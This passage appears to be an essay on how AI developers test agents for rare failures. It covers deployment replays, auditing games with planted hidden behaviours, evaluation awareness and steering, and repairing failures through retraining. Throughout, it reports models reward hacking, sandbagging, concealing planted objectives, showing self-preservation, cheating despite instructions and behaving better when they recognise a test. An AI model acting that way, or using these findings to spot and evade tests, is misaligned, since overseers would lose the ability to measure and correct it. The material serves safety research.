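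Chance can't explain this difference. In a sample of 200,000 turns, a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would produce about 70 cases, while a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 would produce only three or four.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's conversations through GPT-5.4 itself. The model and the mix of conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates had to come from the simulated environment. They also compared these replays with replays of GPT-5.2's conversations to measure the effect of the change in conversations. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

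These two comparisons correspond roughly to the two terms in the earlier formula for the gap between deployment rate and detection rate. The replayed conversations were similar enough to real ones that the difference between T(x) and D(x) added little to the gap. But the model behaved differently in the simulation, so q(x) was far below p(x). There is no sign that GPT-5.4 had recognised a test. Williams and colleagues suspect that the system that generated the simulated responses differed from the one that served real users, a problem they say they have since corrected.

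The episode is a problem for the optimists because OpenAI already knew which failure it was looking for. It had a grader that could recognise the behaviour and a large set of realistic conversations, but it still badly underestimated the problem. However, the failure was easy to measure in real use, and the researchers could trace most of the error to something they could correct. The optimists' argument allows for late discoveries like this, and this one was tolerable because pretending to search the web does little harm.

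OpenAI saw no calculator hacking when it simulated GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The behaviour may well have gone, but the simulation for GPT-5.4 had also suggested that it was nearly gone, so a low count is reassuring only if the simulated environment has become more accurate. The evidence that it has is mixed. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error for misaligned behaviour was a factor of 1.5, but several errors were too large to be due to chance. Changes to the simulation also prevented a fair check of the earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5.

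### Simulating an agent's tools

Replays are harder for agents than for chatbots, because an agent's context includes the files, accounts and services it works with. A single run can depend on hundreds of tool calls. The files may have changed since the original run, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only versions of network services. To measure realism, they had a judge model pick the real continuation of a run from a pair in which the other was simulated. The judge wrongly picked the simulated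 one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, almost the 50% that random guessing would produce.

Later results were a little worse. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge chose the simulated run 42% of the time. The judge was also a newer model, which may have been better at spotting simulations.

A realistic simulation can still miss a failure. Suppose that in real use a server refuses the agent's request, and the agent then uses someone else's password. If the simulated server grants the request, the run may look natural, but the agent will have no reason to misbehave. Williams and colleagues were aware of this problem and gave the simulator the original run, partly so that it could reproduce faults such as a lost connection, because unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. The original run is less useful when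 the new model acts very differently from the old one, because it doesn't show what the tools would have returned.

A better check is whether the simulation reproduces the real failure rates. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's coding runs through GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to the real ones. OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol indicated that it would take seriously misaligned actions (ones a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to) more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then monitored the model's use inside the company and found an increase of similar size. The tests reached the contexts where this agent overstepped its instructions because OpenAI had detailed records of similar work.

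Outside auditors don't have those records. Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat gave fairly good estimates for ordinary conversational failures, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents. About two thirds of the conversations in their sample contained at most two user messages, and few resembled an agent's work. Calculator hacking was among the six categories, so its appearance in GPT-5.1's WildChat replays was somewhat unusual.

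### Looking for a planted behaviour

An auditor can search for the context that triggers a failure instead of waiting for it to appear in a sample of real use. Researchers use auditing games to study how well this works. In these games, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to identify it without being told what it is.

Sheshadri and colleagues summarise two earlier auditing games. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it, and three of four auditing teams found the objective. Taylor and colleagues (2025) used models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. Auditors who could only send prompts and read the replies could not identify the sandbagging models.

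People can't play the same game twice, because afterwards they know the answer, so AuditBench replaces them with an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The agent questions a target model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any is right. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of the 14 behaviours in four ways, which made 56 targets, and ran the agent 16 times on each target with each set of tools.

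| What the auditing agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many user messages written by the target | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies with the opening words fixed in advance | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus results from a standard set of test scenarios | 30.9% |

With ordinary chat alone, the agent reliably found behaviours that show up in everyday replies, such as flattery and self-promotion. It rarely found contextual optimism, which appears only when the user is a researcher at Anthropic. To find it, the agent would have had to come up with the idea of posing as one on its own, and there were many other kinds of user it might have tried.

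The successful tools made the trigger easier to guess, so the auditing agent didn't have to search every possible context. Language models learn to continue text, so an auditor can have the target model write the user's next message instead of a reply. The models with contextual optimism tended to invent users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because their training had contained such users. The agent noticed this, asked for feedback while posing as employees of different AI companies, and discovered the favouritism. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one of the two easier versions of this model and 14 of 16 on the other.

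These tools relied heavily on a second language model, which wrote many different prompts and ran the target on all of them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have the target continue a text, it never did so.

The standard test scenarios came from Petri, an auditing tool that expands short descriptions into whole conversations. Access to Petri's results made the agent better at identifying some behaviours and worse at identifying others. It identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone, but its successes with models that care unusually strongly about animal welfare dropped from 60 runs to 37. Most of the 106 scenarios concerned opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, and the agent spent its time on hypotheses drawn from them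 instead of exploring. A large set of tests can make an audit worse if it directs attention to the wrong contexts.

### Access to the weights and the training data

AuditBench found only a small and unreliable advantage from tools for inspecting or altering a model's internal activity, which might be expected to make auditors less dependent on finding the right prompt. On the models easiest to audit, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained most thoroughly not to confess, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. None of the tools helped with contextual optimism.

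This may be because several of the tools recorded the model's activity on a fixed set of 50 general questions. A behaviour that is active only in a particular context may leave faint traces, or none, when the model is answering something else. Testers who inspect the weights may therefore still need to find the right context.

Internal evidence was more useful when it suggested what to test. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs on one such model. With a tool that breaks the model's activity into labelled features, it found it in 8, because features about AI governance led it to ask about policy. In another case, the same tool pointed to programming problems, and the model's hidden habit was to cheat on impossible ones. The agent missed this because it asked general questions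 about puzzles and code and never tried an impossible problem.

Repeating an audit with the same method is an inefficient way to overcome this. If the chance of success really is 1 in 16, an auditor would need 47 independent audits for a 95% chance of at least one success. The agent found the same scepticism in 15 of 16 runs when it could set the opening words of many varied replies, so two audits with that tool would almost certainly be enough. An auditor's blind spots are systematic too, and changing the method does more to correct them than repeating the audit.

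The form of the training data mattered more than access to the weights. The researchers planted every behaviour in two ways, training some models on documents that described the model as having the behaviour and others on example conversations that showed it. The models trained on documents were easier to audit. Asking them to continue a text worked particularly well, succeeding in more than 80% of runs, presumably because it drew out material like the training documents. An auditor with access to a small training data set could quickly find a planted behaviour by reading the data, but a developer looking for an accidental one has to search a vast amount of data without knowing which part is responsible.

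Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker of two methods for preventing confessions, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger method. For the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which of these models most resembles a future frontier model with a real hidden problem.

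### Planted and natural failures

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour in explicitly, and they cite evidence that such narrow training changes a small part of the model's internal activity in a way that researchers can interpret. A behaviour that emerges gradually from long and varied training may leave no such distinct trace. The test's rules also help the auditor, who knows that there is something to find and is not penalised for nine wrong guesses out of ten. In a real audit, there may be nothing to find, and each wrong guess takes up someone's time.

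Other differences make the planted behaviours harder to find. The researchers trained their models not to confess, whereas many natural failures are visible to anyone who looks at the right run. A grader could recognise calculator hacking, for example, from the model's reasoning and browser use. AuditBench's auditor was also a small model with a modest budget. By comparison, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours before GPT-5.6's release to search automatically for prompts that would defeat the model's safeguards against misuse. That search had a specific target, and a search on the same scale for unknown failures would need some way to recognise them.

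Natural failures may also appear in a wider range of contexts. Contextual optimism depends on one fact about the user, and a test that omits this fact won't reveal it. GPT-5.6 Sol's excessive persistence seems to appear with many kinds of obstacle, such as a missing machine or an unreadable file. A tester who tries a dozen obstacles has a good chance of seeing it, even without thinking of the one that will cause trouble for a user. Determining how far the behavior extends is harder, because each untested obstacle could have its own elicitation probability.

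Auditing benchmarks can't yet measure how often searches find failures that arose naturally, because scoring an auditor requires a list of the right answers. Researchers have that list when they planted the behaviour themselves, but for a model in real use it includes only the failures someone has already noticed.

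## What happens when the agent recognises that it is being tested?

A test can include the right context many times and still miss a failure if the agent behaves better in tests than in real use. In the earlier notation, q(x) is then lower than p(x). One possible reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether it states this or only represents it internally.

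Evaluation awareness defeats a test only if the agent can tell tests from real use, does so during the test without a researcher asking, and this recognition changes the behaviour that the test measures. The evidence that agents can recognise tests is much stronger than the evidence that recognising them changes behaviour.

### A violation that nearly disappears in tests

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 20% of the runs it believes are real and never in runs it believes are tests. If it recognises 95% of tests, it can break the rule only in the remaining 5%, so the observed violation rate is 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%. A tester would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. If the agent recognised none of the tests, the tester would need only 14 runs.

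| Share of tests recognised | Observed violation rate | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 14 |
| 50% | 10% | 29 |
| 80% | 4% | 74 |
| 95% | 1% | 299 |
| 99% | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| 100% | 0% | no number is enough |

If an agent commits no violations in tests it recognises, the observed violation rate is v(1 − r), where v is the rate in runs it takes for real and r is the share of tests it recognises. A tester who doesn't know r therefore can't tell how low v is from a clean result. After 1,500 runs without a violation, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.2% on the observed rate. The corresponding bound on v is 4% if the agent recognised 95% of the tests and 20% if it recognised 99%.

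The table also assumes that the agent has an independent chance of failing to recognise the test in each run. If it always recognises the same 19 scenarios out of 20, repeating those scenarios doesn't help. A tester who runs ten scenarios 30 times each then has only about a 40% chance of including one that the agent takes for real.

### Telling tests from real use

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) had models read transcripts and judge whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. Frontier models could often tell, and could also distinguish tests of ability from tests of safety.

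In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 37 open models on 500 of the chat conversations. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in the original study. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while making it ten times larger added about 0.07.

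Much of this ability turned out to be sensitivity to format. Nayan and colleagues also used a set of prompts in which some tests looked like casual requests and some real requests looked like benchmark questions. On these prompts, the best score fell to 0.622. One version of Google's Gemma 2 dropped from 0.676 on the conversations to 0.508, which is practically the same as guessing.

These were fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones are better at recognising the tests that developers use. Williams and colleagues showed complete runs by GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. The copy classified between 98.9% and 100% of the runs on standard safety, programming and mathematics tests as tests. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

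Carefully built simulations are harder to spot, but models are getting better at spotting them. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes results from AISI. Given one real and one simulated conversation, Opus 4.6 picked out the simulation 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. When shown only a single simulated interaction, Opus 4.6 identified it as a test 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% and 15% for the two older models.

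### Noticing without a prompt

A model that can tell test transcripts from real ones when asked may never consider the question while it is working. The simplest way to check is to search its reasoning and answers for mentions of a test. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being evaluated in 26.8% of runs on tests of scheming, in which a model might covertly work against its developer or user. It did so in only 1.2% of runs on tests of reward hacking, even though a separate copy of the model had identified all of those runs as tests. In real conversations, it did so 0.018% of the time.

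However, counting only explicit mentions of being tested misses some relevant reasoning. Williams and colleagues use the term "metagaming" for reasoning about the oversight process. GPT-5.2 did this in 76% of runs on reward-hacking tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. A model may therefore be thinking about how someone will judge its work without writing that it is in a test.

A fall in how often models mention being tested is not reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of its interactions with AISI, compared with about 11% for each of the two older models, but it was better than both at recognising the simulations. Anthropic concluded that the model is good at telling when it is in a simulation but "not consistently forthright about this awareness".

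Researchers can also look inside a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models with a probe, a simple formula that uses a model's internal activity to score how test-like a prompt seems to the model. In all six, the probe separated test questions from real conversations with a score above 0.7 at the best point in the network. Yet on questions from a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no written sign of awareness. Prompts that the probe scored as more test-like were hardly more likely to produce such a sign, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.19.

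Test questions and real conversations read differently, so a probe can pick up differences in style as well as awareness. But Nayan and colleagues found that probes still worked almost perfectly on reworded questions, even when the rewording made some models much worse at saying whether they were being observed. Rewording a test may therefore stop a model from correctly saying whether it is being tested without removing its internal distinction between tests and real conversations.

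This matters because an obvious way to correct for awareness is to discard the runs in which the agent mentions a test. Suppose the agent from the example takes 1,000 tests. It recognises 950 of them and breaks the rule in 10 of the other 50. If it mentioned the test every time it recognised one, the tester could discard those 950 runs and find the true rate of 20% in the rest. If it mentions the test in only half of them, the tester discards 475 runs and finds a rate of 1.9% in the remaining 525, which is little better than the 1% found by keeping every run.

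### Changing the belief and measuring the behaviour

A model that notices a test may behave well for other reasons. For example, a suspicious request could lead it both to think of a test and to refuse, without the thought causing the refusal. Steering is a way to check whether the thought affects behaviour. Researchers record the model's internal activity on pairs of statements, one describing a test and the other an ordinary situation. Subtracting one recording from the other gives a direction in that activity that roughly represents being in a test. Researchers then strengthen or weaken this direction while the model works and see whether its behaviour changes.

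Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6, using four such directions. As a control, it also steered with directions unrelated to tests, taken from pairs such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Weakening the direction that contrasted a test with a conversation moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, where another model plays the user and tries to bring out bad behaviour. The rate rose above the normal rates of Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5. The other three directions and the controls had much smaller effects.

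Most of the increase came from helping users with harmful requests and following harmful instructions from operators. Deceiving users and seeking power or self-preservation increased less. In three scenarios that gave the model a chance to sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or commit blackmail, misbehaviour stayed near zero however Anthropic steered the model, even in some cases where it mentioned tests far less often. So for violations that resemble an agent acting on its own initiative, the experiment found little sign that the model had behaved well because it recognised the test.

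Anthropic offered two explanations for the increase in misuse. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than its tests suggest. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, so it would also check a real criminal's request and refuse it. In that case, the original tests were accurate, and the steering removed a safeguard that works in deployment. Measuring how often the model treats real harmful requests as possible tests would help to decide between the two explanations.

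*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Nemotron 49B, an open model, to be more or less aware that it was being tested. Strengthening this awareness reduced the model's rate of self-preserving behaviour from 56.7% to 39.9%, but weakening it had almost no effect. The model may have had little awareness to remove, since words suggesting awareness appeared in only 0.8% of its unsteered responses. The result shows that awareness can change this behaviour, but not that it had distorted the original measurement.

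Another experiment found the opposite effect. When Nayan and colleagues steered a small Llama model towards "evaluation", it became more likely to comply with harmful requests, and when they steered it towards "deployment", it became less likely. The rate moved by 7.5 percentage points. They also told 35 models what situation they were in. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response reduced average compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real reduced it to 12.2%. Because both statements reduced compliance, the first probably works at least partly by drawing attention to the stakes, and a belief in being tested may have little to do with it.

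Researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean different things, which causes some of the confusion. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of awareness and its effects across their models, and only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. The models that were best at recognising tests were the least affected by changes in how a harmful request was framed. How well a model told tests from real conversations did not predict how clearly a probe could find that distinction inside the model. A developer who reports that a model has "low evaluation awareness" therefore needs to say which measure they used.

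### Tests of ability and tests of safety

The kind of test the model thinks it is taking also matters. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) collected 500 responses from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they made the model think of tests unusually often. Another model then sorted the responses by what Qwen had written about a test in its reasoning.

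| What the model's reasoning mentioned | Share of responses that refused |
|---|---|
| No test | 34.7% |
| A test of its abilities | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety | 79.8% |
| Both | 54.1% |
| A test of no particular kind | 77.2% |

A model has a reason to comply if it thinks the user is checking whether it can follow complicated instructions, and a reason to refuse if it thinks the user is checking its limits. Responses that mentioned a test of ability complied more often than those that mentioned a test of safety. This could be because some requests are more dangerous and also look more like safety tests, but the difference remained when the researchers averaged over requests so that each counted equally, with compliance rates of 57.3% for ability tests and 25.2% for safety tests.

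To check for cause and effect, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted sentences about one or the other kind of test into reasoning that had not mentioned any. They report that 10 of 11 sentences shifted compliance in the predicted direction. But the paper contradicts itself about which direction that was, so the causal result is less secure than the correlation.

If agents make the same distinction, the 20% example is too pessimistic for some tests. Suppose the agent still recognises 95% of tests, but classifies 60% of all its tests as tests of ability and behaves in those as it would in real use. The observed violation rate is then 13% instead of 1%, and 22 runs are enough. Testers might therefore benefit from placing the opportunity to break a rule inside what looks like an ordinary test of ability. METR and AISI found much of their evidence of cheating while measuring what agents could do.

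### The missing verdict on Opus 4.6

Heidari and colleagues write that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model voiced awareness of being tested so often that the evaluations were unreliable. The evaluator was Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of scheming, and the model was Opus 4.6. Apollo received two early versions, on 24 and 26 January 2026. According to a statement Apollo co-wrote for the system card, preliminary testing found no egregious misalignment, but the model often voiced awareness of being tested. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it believed it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop.

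The account is therefore broadly right, but time was also a factor. Apollo did not find that the model's awareness of being tested had hidden any misbehaviour. According to the statement, Apollo's testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

AISI also tested an early version of Opus 4.6, over three working days. It found no sabotage of safety research, but warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have affected its behaviour. One evaluator may therefore be able to reach a verdict when another cannot. The model voiced suspicion in 2.3% of interactions in AISI's tests, while Apollo observed high levels. These results are hard to compare because the two organisations used different scenarios, but the contrast suggests that how often a model voices suspicion depends heavily on the test.

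### Choices and slips

An agent that thinks it is being tested can choose not to break a rule, but it can't choose to avoid a slip that it doesn't foresee. If the agent in the example garbled a command in 20% of its runs instead of breaking a rule, 14 runs would still be enough to see the failure, even if the agent recognised the tests. Recognition therefore hides violations more than it hides chance errors. It also does little to hide systematic slips, since an agent that forgets instructions during long runs will presumably forget them during long tests.

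An agent that recognises it is being tested may be able to suppress a violation in the runs that people are examining. This weakens the optimists' argument that violations should be easier to find than chance errors because they have a stable cause.

Agents might also take more care when they recognise a test, for example by rereading their instructions or checking their work, which would make slips rarer in tests too. Suppose this extra care prevents three quarters of the slips in every test the agent recognises. The observed slip rate would be 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 5.75%, and catching a slip would take 51 runs. That is well above the 14 needed without extra care, but far below the 299 needed to catch the violation. The asymmetry would disappear only if care prevented nearly every slip, and the agent would have to foresee the slips to do that.

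There is a little direct evidence on whether awareness of being tested makes a model more careful. Anthropic weakened this awareness in Opus 4.6 while the model answered questions about laboratory protocols and molecular cloning. If awareness had been making the model more careful, its accuracy should have fallen, but accuracy did not change significantly. The experiment was meant to detect deliberate underperformance. Weakening awareness would have raised accuracy if the model had been underperforming, so the two effects could in principle have cancelled out. Short biology questions also give a model much less opportunity for extra care than a task with hundreds of steps, so the question remains open for agents.

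What a developer should do about an agent that behaves better in tests depends partly on why it does so. If the agent is merely more careful when it expects someone to check its work, the developer could tell it to expect checks in real use as well. This is much less likely to work if the agent can tell whether an announced check will really happen and breaks the rule whenever it expects to get away with it.

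Some violations appear freely in tests because the agent has no reason to hide them. An agent that doesn't regard cheating as wrong, or thinks the tester wants a high score, may cheat more in a test than in real use. Believing that its surroundings are simulated could also make an agent bolder, since nobody would seem to get hurt. An agent that recognises a test is most likely to hide the violations it expects the tester to object to, and these probably include many of the most serious ones.

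### More realistic tests

The most direct response is to make tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do this with Petri, an auditing tool in which a model simulates the users and tools. Without further guidance, that model could invent suspiciously convenient tools or return obviously fake results, so the researchers inspected the traffic of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and copied its tools and pattern of requests. They then asked models to tell simulated runs of ordinary coding tasks from real runs from AISI's own use of Claude Code. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

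The models still found scenarios with an opportunity for sabotage more test-like than real work. Souly and colleagues explain this by separating awareness that comes from the environment, such as a fake tool result, from awareness that comes from the task. Better engineering can remove the fake tool result, but asking an agent to retrain its own replacement would still be unusual, and a model that knows how people usually use it may reasonably suspect a test.

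However, suspicion that comes from the task would also arise if someone gave the agent the same task in real use. Let f be the share of real runs in a given context that the agent takes for tests. If it breaks the rule only in runs it takes for real, the rate is v(1 − f) in real use and v(1 − r) in tests, so

q(x) / p(x) = (1 − r) / (1 − f)

Assume an agent fails only when it believes it isn't being tested. If it recognises 95% of tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, the failure rate measured in the test is one nineteenth of the real rate. If the task is so unusual that the agent mistakes 90% of real cases for tests, the measured rate is half the real one. The distortion depends on the difference between these two percentages in the same context, so a high recognition rate alone doesn't show that a test is misleading.

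f may be higher than average in the contexts that matter most here. When Anthropic monitored Opus 4.6's training, it found that the model sometimes wondered whether it was in a test when it was stuck and believed the task was impossible. In one case, the task required a database that nobody had set up. Agents often break rules when something blocks their task, so the same obstacles may lead an agent both to break rules and to suspect a test, in real use as well. If so, tests with obstacles would be more representative than their recognition rates suggest. Nobody appears to have measured f separately for blocked tasks.

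Another technique is to rewind the conversation. In Petri, when the model under test voices suspicion, the simulating model can return to an earlier point and continue differently. Souly and colleagues note that the simulating model may end up finding a version in which it fails to notice the tested model's awareness, rather than one in which the tested model is unaware. They expect the effect to be minor with current models, but stronger pressure to find runs without suspicion would make it worse.

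Researchers tested four models, including GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, and found no sabotage. They acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it, in which case their tests could have missed it.

### The limits of steering

Steering doesn't need a perfect simulation, because it acts directly on the model's belief that it is being tested. But too much steering damages the model's output, and Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B sometimes returned empty answers. Anthropic used roughly the strongest setting that avoided such problems, and even then only one of its four steering directions had a sizeable effect on misbehaviour. A weak result may mean that awareness doesn't matter or that the steering left much of it in place.

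Steering can also change the kind of test awareness a model shows, as well as the amount. When Zhuang and Aranguri steered Qwen3-32B towards awareness, the share of its test-related reasoning that concerned only safety fell from 43.9% to 19.4%, while the share that concerned only ability rose from 28.9% to 57.0%. When they steered it away from awareness, the safety share was 37.7%. A measured drop in overall awareness therefore doesn't show whether the kind that leads to refusals has also dropped.

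Steering also requires access to the model's internal activity, which outside testers usually don't have. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Claude Haiku 4.5 showed signs of test awareness in 42.6% of its responses and had a low self-preservation rate of 12.7%. Without steering, the researchers could not tell whether the model was well behaved or only behaved well because it had recognised the test.

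### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation takes its prompts from real conversations, so the usual clues that it is a test are mostly absent. Williams and colleagues applied the same three measures of awareness to real conversations, to replays of such conversations through GPT-5.2, and to standard tests.

| | Real conversations | Replays | Tests of scheming | Tests of reward hacking |
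|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoned explicitly about being evaluated | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoned about the oversight process | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly came from people who were trying out its abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

At these classification rates, the agent that breaks a rule in 20% of the runs it believes are real would break it in 18.9% of runs in real use and 19.0% of replays. A tester would need 15 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the violation. The same chance would take more than 1,300 runs even on the standard test that GPT-5.2 recognised least often, which it identified as a test 98.9% of the time. This comparison is probably too harsh on standard tests, because it assumes that the agent notices during the run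 everything it could notice when asked afterwards.

Replays lose much of this advantage when the agent breaks the rule only in an unusual context. Fifteen replays are enough only if each one gives the agent an opportunity to break the rule. If testers invent scenarios to create more opportunities, the task again gives the agent reason to suspect a test. Testers can avoid this by replaying real conversations in which something blocked the agent, but only if earlier agents have already met the same obstacle.

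The awareness rates in the table also come from chat conversations with GPT-5.2. An agent working through replayed tasks can check files, accounts and tool results for inconsistencies over hundreds of steps, and a later model may notice clues that GPT-5.2 missed. Developers therefore need to measure recognition again for each new model and each kind of work. A replay that the model believes is real can still give a wrong prediction, as OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking did, if the simulated environment differs from the real one in a way that affects the model's behaviour.

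## Does a fix remove the failure or only its appearance in tests?

A developer who has found a systematic failure still has to remove its cause. A programmer can often confirm a repair by reading the corrected code, but a developer who retrains an agent has to judge the repair from the agent's behaviour. In practice that means running more tests, often of the same kind that originally missed the failure.

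### How developers repair an agent

The most direct method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects contexts where the agent fails, pairs each with a good response, and adjusts the weights to make those responses more likely.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need example responses. The model attempts each task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more probable. In a widely used version called GRPO, an attempt's score r counts only relative to the other attempts in its group:

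advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If every attempt in a group gets the same score, no attempt has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the group. Suppose each group has four attempts and each attempt fails independently with probability p. The share of groups with both failures and successes is 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴, which is 87.5% when p is 0.5 but about 4% when p is 0.01. Rare failures are therefore hard to train away for much the same reason that they are hard to find, which is that they seldom appear in a small number of attempts.

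A developer can also change what the grader rewards, for example by subtracting a penalty λ whenever the agent breaks a rule. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, worked out how large the penalty has to be. If the best rule-breaking run scores V₁ before the penalty and the best run within the rules scores V₂, following the rules scores higher only if λ > V₁ − V₂. This assumes that the grader detects every violation, as it did in Shen's simulated tasks. If it detects only a share s of them, the average penalty is sλ, so λ has to exceed (V₁ − V₂) / s. If V₁ − V₂ is 0.4, a penalty of 1 is enough when the grader detects 50% of violations but not when it detects 30%.

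Shen trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on tasks where breaking a stated rule earned more than any honest strategy. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks posed this conflict, the model broke the rule profitably in 97.9% of runs on one such task. Adding a penalty for violations only partly removed those the model had already learned, but the penalty's effect carried over to new situations. On 32 unfamiliar tasks, a model trained with the penalty finished without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for a model trained on the task reward alone.

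Changing the agent's instructions changes its context but not its weights, in the hope that p(x) is lower in the new context. This is quick and easy but unreliable. For example, o3 kept planning to cheat after METR told it not to. A monitor, usually another model, reads the run as it happens and can stop an action or call in a person, but it doesn't change the agent.

Nobody can read from retrained weights how a change made by any of these methods will carry over to other contexts. A programmer who corrects a faulty line of code, by contrast, can see from the new line what the program will do with inputs nobody has tried.

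### Removing, narrowing and blocking

A fix removes the cause if p(x) falls in every context, including untested ones. It narrows the failure if p(x) falls in contexts like the ones used for the repair but stays high elsewhere. It blocks the effects if the agent still tries to do the wrong thing but something stops it.

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 20% of runs, and the developer applies a fix that works perfectly in one of these senses. The table shows the share of runs that break the rule in three checks.

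| What the fix did | Old tests | New contexts that resemble those where the agent learned the failure | Old tests with the monitor recording but not intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the cause | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Narrowed the contexts | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Blocked the effects | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Rerunning the old tests, the usual check, can't distinguish the three, no matter how many times the developer does it. Another useful check is to train the repaired model further on unrelated work and test it again, because developers rarely leave a model unchanged for long.

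Narrowing a failure or blocking it can still be worthwhile. A failure that survives only in contexts no user will create does no harm, and a good monitor protects people even when nobody understands the cause. But the developer needs to know whether the fix narrowed the failure or blocked it, because a blocked failure comes back as soon as someone runs the model without the monitor.

### Ten failures repaired automatically

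The best evidence that developers can repair known failures comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In this study, agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (caving in to what the user believes), reward hacking and privacy violations. Each failure occurred in a released open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Nobody had planted the failures, which makes the study more realistic than an auditing game.

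Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and sent it to a separate evaluator. It could not use test data or copy the answers of a stronger model. The evaluator scored the result on three to five benchmarks by the share of the possible improvement it had achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

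It then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 0. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by fixing only one symptom.

For each failure, Chen and colleagues tested the fixes on a benchmark the agents had never seen, drawn from a different domain, scenario or format. The leading method beat the original model on all ten benchmarks. They also ran Petri, the auditing tool, in conversations of one, three and five turns, and the repaired models did better for almost every failure and conversation length. The same methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents could optimise only one benchmark, however, the improvement did not generalise, so testing broadly during the repair seems to matter a great deal.

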